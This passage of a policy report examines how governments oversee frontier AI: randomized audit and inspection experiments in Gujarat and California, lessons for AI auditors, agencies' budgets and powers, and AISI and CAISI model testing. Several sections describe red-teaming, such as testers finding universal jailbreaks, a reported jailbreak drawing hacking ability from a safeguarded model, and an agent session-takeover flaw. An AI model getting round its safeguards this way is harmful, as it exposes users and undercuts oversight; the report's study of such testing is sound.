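About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reform, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants and falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

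Accurate reports led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, probably because only those plants expected the regulator to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10 percent of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time.

Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because they had too few plants to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They warn that two years may be too short to show whether re-checkers would eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the regulator's involvement in the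 study from the start among the reasons the findings influenced policy.

### More inspections without better information

In the same years the team ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the regulator's own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit study. Half stayed on the usual schedule, which had averaged about 1.2 inspections per plant in the previous year, and the other half received roughly twice as many. The regulator chose where to send its usual inspections, but the researchers assigned the extra ones at random.

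Doubling inspections raised compliance with pollution limits only slightly, and the increase barely met a lenient standard of statistical significance. The random visits found far fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it suspected most up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the random assignment.

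Even the regulator's own choices were based on poor information. Inspectors had collected pollution readings at only about 42 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the extra visits, and they treated those reports the same as the others. They took no action at about 83 percent of the points where they could have acted against a plant.

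One plant's file shows how much effort enforcement could take. The regulator ordered it to close in January 2009, and it installed new equipment 16 days later. After two more inspections, the regulator ordered it to close again in May. The plant changed its production process only after this second order, and the regulator let it reopen in June. By contrast, a letter the researchers sent to some plants reminding them of the pollution limits had no significant effect.

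### Injuries and jobs in California

Random inspections worked better in California, where the state's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections by lottery in industries with high injury rates. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. It used workers' compensation claims, which cover treatment and lost wages, to measure how injuries changed in each group.

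Inspected workplaces had about 9 percent fewer injuries than the others, and their compensation costs were 26 percent lower. Employers worried about another visit might have pressed workers not to report minor injuries, but that alone would not have reduced costs so much, since most compensation goes to serious injuries, which are hard to hide.

The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or whether the firm survived. This is good evidence against the claim that inspections ruin businesses, although a small loss of jobs could go unnoticed among 818 workplaces. The Gujarat experiment also supports this conclusion, since 12.3 percent of the plants with extra inspections had closed by the end, compared with 13.5 percent of the others.

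Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That claim goes beyond what the experiment showed, because the experiment covered one state and many inspections follow a complaint or an accident rather than random selection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same team's later study of a federal program aimed at workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate. In a 2023 paper on that program, Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. They estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

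Choosing targets well therefore mattered in both countries, but random visits did much more good in California, possibly because a safety inspector can see an unguarded saw and order the employer to fix it, whereas a laboratory has to test wastewater. The Gujarat regulator also already visited many of its worst offenders, so the extra visits went mostly to plants it had little intention of punishing.

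### How far the results carry over to AI

Auditors of AI face much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier companies currently choose and pay their own evaluators. It compares these evaluators to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before 2008. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Several proposals would license AI auditors, but certification did not stop Gujarat's auditors from filing false reports.

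Re-checking worked in Gujarat because two honest engineers with the same equipment would get similar readings from the same chimney, but two honest evaluators may get different results from the same AI model. *Audit tools of the trade*, a 2026 experiment on AI models that audit other AI models, found that the results depended heavily on which auditor examined which model. GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, for example, differed sharply on how often a DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests. If the second test of a dangerous ability contradicts the first, the first evaluator may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled at drawing out what the model can do. Paying evaluators to match the re-check could also lead them to copy one another's methods.

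Some facts about AI companies are easier to re-check. A second evaluator could establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it tested the version it released, and how many employees could copy the model's weights. Those checks would catch a dishonest report, but they would not show whether the tests were any good.

AI companies can influence their evaluators through access as well as money. A Gujarat auditor needed little more than a day at the plant, but an AI evaluator needs the model, internal records and enough time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting what evaluators could see and giving them very little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor might still think future work or continued access depends on a favorable report. Paying evaluators from a common pool would not remove that fear unless they also had a right to access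 that the company could not withdraw.

An evaluator's independence depends on how the whole test is arranged as well as on who the evaluator is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes this argument about joint testing by several governments. In one exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but it did not decide how to score the results, and the tests ran on the lead country's platform. Even an entirely honest Kenyan team could therefore be unable to repeat the work on its own.

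The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to assign auditors at random. Gujarat had enough plants and auditors to do this, but an evaluator may need months to learn how one AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's affairs. They also note that a few well-known auditors may care more about their reputations than dozens of obscure ones, although concern for reputation did not keep the big American rating agencies accurate. However, a regulator with only five or ten companies to oversee can visit them all. It still has to choose which models, tests and security practices to examine, and it will choose badly without incident reports and employees willing to talk.

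Rare disasters would be very hard to study by experiment. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and inspections halve that risk at five of them. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 70 disasters to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and that many would take around 900 years to occur. Researchers would have to measure warning signs instead, such as security breaches or false test reports, and hope that companies with fewer of them are also less likely to cause a catastrophe. A 9 percent reduction in injuries is a clear success for a workplace agency. The same reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe might also be very valuable, but most of the risk would remain.

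The finding about jobs may not apply to AI either. Workplace inspections rarely delay a product, but a government that required testing before release could delay a model by weeks while a competitor launched. The California data can't show how much such a delay would hurt a company or a country.

### Experiments on AI evaluators

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied who chooses or pays the evaluators of AI models. Randomized trials are common in AI research, but they usually compare people given access to a model with people who lack it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers who run such trials to disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing, including free access.

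The closest work, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the press and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the institutions' decisions. In the main experiment, keeping tests secret instead of publishing them brought scores closer to what customers got from the models on most tests, but widened the gap on a few.

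Dave and colleagues also simulated a captured evaluator. Capture affected market concentration in opposite directions depending on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions, and they ran the language-model version only twice. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses for others to test, and its results on capture are too limited to support even a tentative policy.

A randomized experiment would be possible, though probably not with whole companies. If six companies took part and three of them were randomly chosen to get independently assigned auditors, there would be only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the auditors had no effect, those three would all do better than the others one time in 20 by chance. Researchers could get more data by randomly assigning evaluators to individual model releases, or by re-running a random fifth of the tests that companies report.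 The second design would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, and a government laboratory could carry it out if companies had to keep each tested version of a model and hand it over on request.

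## Staff, money and legal powers

A government laboratory that re-ran companies' tests would need skilled engineers and a legal right to access the models. AISI has the engineers but has to ask companies for access. The EU AI Office can demand access, but only some of its staff work on the safety of frontier systems.

### What each body has

| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office | California | New York |
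|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125 in 2025 | No separate agency | New office |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan | About £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget | Part of state budget | Part of state budget |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes | Gets the reports the law requires | Gets the reports the law requires |
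| Can it test before release? | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can examine models, but has no routine test before release | No | No |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | No |
| Maximum fine | None | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

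CAISI cannot block a model's release, although its parent, the Commerce Department, can restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The EU AI Office has much wider powers but no routine right to test each model before launch, so it would usually have to act on a developer's documents, a complaint or a warning from its panel of scientific advisers.

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires, and the attorney general brings any case for a fine. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

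CAISI's headcount is an estimate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the equivalent of 82 full-time jobs in 2026 for the agency's whole AI program, which includes CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. AISI's figure leaves out nontechnical staff and comes from the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology department that AISI then belonged to. The EU AI Office's total includes people who promote AI research and adoption. When the Commission organized the office in 2024, only one of its five units was for AI safety.

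### Conflicting budget figures

Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $15 million figure also includes half of a $10 million loan, because Transformer spreads the loan over two years. The loan came in July 2024 from a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). CAISI seems to have been slow to use it, since Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists only $6.2 million as committed.

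A second loan of that size looks unlikely. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that both chambers' bills would give the fund only $5 million for the whole government in 2027, and that the fund now prefers borrowers to repay in full. So $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on. The $55 million sometimes mentioned in discussions of CAISI is for all of NIST's AI work, according to congressional wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

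The figure of £66 million a year for AISI comes from an opinion column in Mint, and other reports support it. The column also says the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, presumably for several years. At about $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is $86 million, which is 8.6 times a CAISI budget of $10 million and 5.7 times one of $15 million. This explains why the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times the funding. Some of AISI's money goes to other researchers, and the institute reports more than £15 million in grants.

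### Staff per company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The number of staff per company overseen differs greatly between agencies. The calculations below use round figures for the NRC in 2025 and the OCC in 2024, assume CAISI has 40 people, and count five AI developers.

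| Body | Staff | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 2,800 | 20 reactor operators | 140 |
| OCC | 3,500 | 1,050 banks | 3.3 |
| AISI | 100 | 5 developers | 20 |
| CAISI | 40 | 5 developers | 8 |

This measure is crude, since by it even CAISI is better staffed than a major bank supervisor. The OCC's average doesn't reflect that it keeps permanent teams at the largest banks, while a small-town bank may see examiners once every 12 to 18 months. The NRC's staff also oversee hospitals and laboratories that use radioactive material and review designs for new reactors. Neither agency regulates a product that changes every few months.

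The NRC has a budget of roughly $940 million for 94 reactors, or $10 million per reactor. Congress gives CAISI that same $10 million for the entire American AI industry. The NRC charges the companies it regulates for nearly all of its budget, and the OCC is also funded by fees, while CAISI has to ask Congress for money every year.

### Are the fines large enough?

In the earlier example of two AI companies deciding whether to test fully, a fine deters a company from cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. California's maximum fine is $1 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, which means it took in that amount about every 40 minutes.

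If OpenAI launched a model a week early by skipping a test that its safety framework promised, and the model raised that week's revenue by 5 percent, the company would gain about $12.5 million. California's fine would be far too small to deter the company, even if the state caught every such violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue, about $390 million, would be enough if the EU AI Office caught one such violation in 31.

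The example makes California's law look weaker than it is. Running a popular model is expensive, so $12.5 million in revenue yields a smaller profit. A skipped test might also count as several violations, and a public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules could cost it more in lost customers than the fine would. Europe's law may be weaker than it looks, because the Commission must set fines in proportion to the violation and could rarely justify the maximum. Even so, a fixed fine deters AI companies less as they grow, unlike a fine set as a percentage of revenue.

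### Why governments struggle to hire

Under the salaries NIST has proposed for 34 new posts at CAISI, most technical jobs would pay $143,913 or $169,279. Two of them have the title "member of technical staff", which AI companies use for similar jobs that pay several times as much, including stock. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that recruiting for government is hard in general, and that recruiting people who test AI models is even harder. He wants experts to work for the government temporarily.

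Pay is probably not the whole explanation. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that Britain exempted AISI from the usual civil service pay limits. But in 2025 AISI advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000 ($190,000), which is not much more than CAISI's top salary and far below what a frontier company would pay. AISI has still attracted over 100 technical staff, and CAISI has some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Interesting work and access to unreleased models seem to make up for some of the pay gap, if the government provides enough posts.

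Federal agencies have taken about 100 days on average to hire someone, and NIST has budgeted for the new CAISI posts to be vacant for a quarter of their first year. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would nearly double in that time.

Security clearances can add months to hiring. A tester who checks whether a model could help build a weapon may need classified information to judge its answers. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would help hospitals and utilities deal with an AI-assisted attack. In September 2026 it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*) as it tried to rebuild after cuts the year before.

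People who know frontier models best usually have a financial interest in them. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. A researcher with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore have to sell them, which can be hard when the company is private, or avoid working on that company's models. A past employer can also be a problem, as it was for the former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed as CAISI's director after four days. Temporary appointments make recruiting easier, but they bring in people who expect to return to the industry, which increases the danger of cultural capture.

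The 2025 staff cuts removed people the government would need in an AI emergency. The Treasury has lost 33,000 employees since January 2025, nearly 2,200 of them in IT management, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*. Senate appropriators want the department to brief them on whether AI could exploit unknown software flaws at banks. NIST's main research account fell from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Its AI program gained 12 positions over the same period, so the cuts were in other fields.

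### Orders that agencies did not carry out

Agencies sometimes fail to do what the law already requires. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford examined two executive orders and a statute on AI from 2019 and 2020. They searched public records for evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements in these documents, and found it for fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies that had to publish a list of their AI uses had not done so, including some that clearly used machine learning.

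The study relied on public information, so agencies may have done some of the work without announcing it. Most of the requirements concerned the government's own use of AI, which should be easier to manage than other people's. Agencies did better when the White House paid closer attention. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 management and hiring requirements in President Biden's October 2023 order and found in 2024 that agencies had carried out all of them.

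More recent evidence from the Pentagon is less encouraging. Its Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 positions by February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganization. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

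### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress once had its own experts on technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and over 23 years the office wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees. A board of 12 legislators, split evenly between the parties, approved the reports. Republicans led by House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

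GAO's science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies Congress, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the old office. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent would need about $100 million a year, and says it would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than in the 1990s.

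Congressional staff often do not know where to start on AI. Samuel Hammond, also of the foundation, describes aides who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to "do something on AI". They need someone independent who can tell them which company claims to doubt and what a lobbyist has left out. Much of the available help comes from company briefings and from fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices. Critics say some of these fellowships have ties to the industry. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, more than twice CAISI's appropriation.

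*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to help write bills and to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess AI incidents quickly. Those contacts may be useful in the first hours of an emergency, but a caucus has no technical staff comparable to the old office's.

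### Tests that regulation takes for granted

More staff would not solve every problem, because some proposed rules depend on tests that do not exist. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically feasible and whether any agency could carry them out. They concluded that a disclosure law might require facts that companies cannot measure, and that an agency without its own experts could not check the answers. A registration threshold might not reflect how dangerous a model is, and a licensing authority would need a safety standard that held across thousands of uses. They also concluded that no agency had the resources to audit AI systems.

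Guha and colleagues' example of a weak test concerns biological weapons. In 2023, MIT researchers reported that students with no scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four possible pandemic viruses, along with advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and the MIT exercise had not measured how much the chatbots added to what students could find anyway. Today's models are far more capable, so the result may well be different now, but a regulator would still need that comparison before it could justify blocking a release.

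AI agents have made testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a test would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world.

Governments may be least equipped to oversee AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls such AI possibly the most important safety question of the coming decade and says policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward it. Someone would therefore have to develop a measure before a law could limit how fast AI improves itself. Much of that work would fall to CAISI or AISI, so their research budgets matter as much as the number of models they can test.

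### The bills to fund CAISI

The White House's budget for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million. With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. Only $3.7 million of the extra money would go to salaries in the first year, and much of the rest would pay for contracts, equipment and other services.

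The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent overall, with cuts of 35 percent to biotechnology and 5 percent to cybersecurity. CAISI tests models in both fields, and it would have fewer resources to draw on elsewhere in NIST.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

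Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, explaining that nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that there was also a procedural reason, because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million a year for three years, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

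Obernolte's bill would also make hiring easier. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but he withdrew that one too.

The bill would leave CAISI without regulatory powers. Testing would remain voluntary, and no federal, state or local government could use information that a company gave the center to regulate the company's related activities. That protection might make companies more willing to cooperate, but if CAISI learned from a company's files that the company had skipped a promised test, California could not use those files to fine it. In terms of the deterrence condition, the government would know more without becoming more likely to punish a violation.

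These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027. Trahan is already reworking a separate frontier AI bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits for AI that helps build new models.

### Whether capacity has to come first

Governments may lack staff partly because they lack legal powers. Legislators have little reason to fund an office that cannot enforce anything, and good engineers may prefer to work for one whose findings companies cannot ignore. The Environmental Protection Agency had about 4,000 employees when it opened in 1970. Congress passed a strict clean air law that year and a clean water law two years later, and by 1972 the agency had more than 8,000 employees. If Congress had waited for the agency to be fully staffed before passing these laws, it might have ended up with neither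 the laws nor the staff.

AISI is evidence to the contrary, because it became the best-funded body of its kind without any regulatory powers. Political support seems to have mattered more than such powers. The Pentagon's empty posts also show that new jobs can go unfilled. The EU took a middle course, setting the AI Office's powers in law in 2024 but delaying enforcement until August 2026, which gave the office two years to hire.

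OpenAI wants Congress to first fund CAISI and give it flexible hiring rules, then require the most capable models to undergo its tests before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed a deadline for lack of staff or computers, the company could launch without penalty. That would prevent a slow agency from holding up the industry. But companies would also face less scrutiny whenever Congress underfunded CAISI, so they would have a reason to lobby against its budget. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models would make CAISI's competence matter much more, since a mistaken test could keep a safe model off the market.

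Counting CAISI's staff also understates what the US government knows. OpenAI points out that federal agencies have intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. A company cannot easily test whether a model gives accurate advice on building a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, to build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In 2025 the company reported that the filter was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

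AI might let a small agency do more. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, by two executives at Norm Ai, suggests that agencies hire engineers to work beside their lawyers and use AI agents for a first review of applications. Norm Ai would benefit if such tools spread, but the idea is sensible. CAISI could have AI agents run thousands of routine tests and leave its few experts to investigate unusual results, though it would need money for computing and a way to check the agents' work.

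Secret information helps only if the testers receive it. OpenAI wants the White House to order national security agencies to lend staff to CAISI and share data with it, while Obernolte's bill would only require CAISI's director to consult those agencies. An intelligence agency may have good reasons not to share its best information with an office whose staff come from AI companies and may soon return to them.

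## What happened when governments tested models or intervened

By early December 2026, Britain's AISI had tested dozens of frontier models, the US government had briefly forced two off the market, and the EU and California had begun using their new laws. Each did better at some of a regulator's five tasks than at others:

| Task | AISI | US government | EU AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
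| Learning what companies are doing | Well, when companies cooperate | Partly, through voluntary access | Partly, and sometimes from the press | Poorly |
| Testing models | Well | Skilled testers with little influence | No test announced | No such role |
| Deciding what is allowed | No power | Quickly, but by no published standard | No decision yet | No power over releases |
| Enforcing decisions | No power | Forcefully | Requests for information only | One subpoena |
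| Responding to incidents | Advice to other agencies | No clear lead | Slowly | Slowly |

These ratings rest on public information, and AISI and CAISI keep much of their work confidential.

### AISI's tests

AISI cannot force companies to hand over models, and few did at first. Leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but five months later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything close to pre-release access. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch and published the results. Early access has since become common, but companies still control the timing. Google told *TIME* in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it.

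AISI mainly examines whether a model could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or break into computers, how much it can do on its own, and how well its safeguards hold. Its testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around those safeguards. Jailbreaks can be narrow, working for one kind of request, or universal, working for almost any.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The expert testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. They needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

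Six months later, testers found safeguards even harder to break. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, although the company expected that somebody eventually would.

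In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, a claim that could have been advertising. AISI also tested a preview version of the model. It was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the model might do worse against a well-guarded company.

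The clearest evidence that AISI's work has had an effect comes from the companies. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards, some of which led to fixes. Anthropic wrote that same month that it had restructured its safeguards because of one discovery by government testers. Companies choose which fixes to publicize, and outsiders don't know how many warnings they did not act on. But companies have little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in their own products.

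OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI may report more of its findings privately. In 2025 it found a way for an attacker to take over a user's session with an OpenAI agent, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

AISI also has influence inside the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its findings can therefore reach people who protect hospitals and banks, even if the developer does nothing. But AISI does not certify models as safe, and a company that dislikes its results can release the model anyway. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which would have the power to act on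 AISI's findings.

### CAISI loses two directors

CAISI also has respected testers, but its leaders have not stayed long. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

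Burns's appointment raised a legitimate concern, since the head of a testing office should not favor a former employer. But officials knew where he had worked when they hired him, and they could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. Other researchers at frontier companies could conclude from his removal that their employer's politics might end a government career in a week.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees CAISI, took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

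### The June executive order

In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before launch. Concern about Mythos had prompted the order. CGTN reports that an early draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies wanted 14. The White House had seemed ready to announce the order some weeks earlier but pulled back after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president and warned that it would slow innovation and help China. White House staff had believed Sacks supported the order.

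The 30 days are a maximum, and a company can offer a model for two days, or not at all, without breaking the law. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The new order restored part of that system but made it voluntary.

The order still moved the administration toward oversight. Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, both welcomed it, though Aguirre also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse could help a hospital whether or not an AI developer had submitted its model for testing.

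### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter cited national security without giving details. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

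CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not immediately tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

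Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable but barred a German bank from using it to repair its software. Read literally, the order also shut out AISI's British testers, who had helped test Fable before launch.

#### The evidence

The government believed someone had found a jailbreak that gave Fable's users abilities close to those of Mythos. Amazon was the government's source, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon had little to gain from a false alarm because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, though it also develops its own AI models.

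Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and a demonstration turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. If other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, as Anthropic said, then taking Fable away protected almost nobody.

The government has not published its evidence, so almost everything known about the jailbreak comes from the company, which had an interest in getting its product back. Officials might have had secret information about how someone was using the technique, or they might have mistaken an ordinary request to repair software for the first step of an attack, since the two are hard to tell apart.

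Anthropic also argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new models, because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. This objection is serious even for people who favor strict rules, because in the earlier model of two companies deciding whether to test, a penalty works only if it falls more often on careless companies than on careful ones. If every model has a narrow jailbreak, recalling models for having one would punish both kinds of company about equally and give neither a reason to test more. A better standard would depend on how much extra harm the jailbreak made possible. Measuring that requires comparative testing, which is the kind of work CAISI exists to do.

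#### Who decided

CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer reports that this work had little effect on the outcome. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but it followed a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

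Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on bringing the models back. Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos from June 28 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the order.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases. The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that extends this last promise to "future models". The arrangement, which grew out of an emergency order about two models, is open-ended, and Congress never voted on it.

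#### What Anthropic could contest

Anthropic had few legal options. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. The company could have applied for licenses, asked the department to reconsider, or raised constitutional claims. It might also have argued that letting someone use a model over the internet is not an export, since the user never receives the model itself. Any of these would probably have taken longer than 19 days.

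Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, though it had sued the Pentagon a few months earlier. In the Pentagon dispute, the government had stopped buying from the company, whereas this order shut down a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic still maintained that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

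### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

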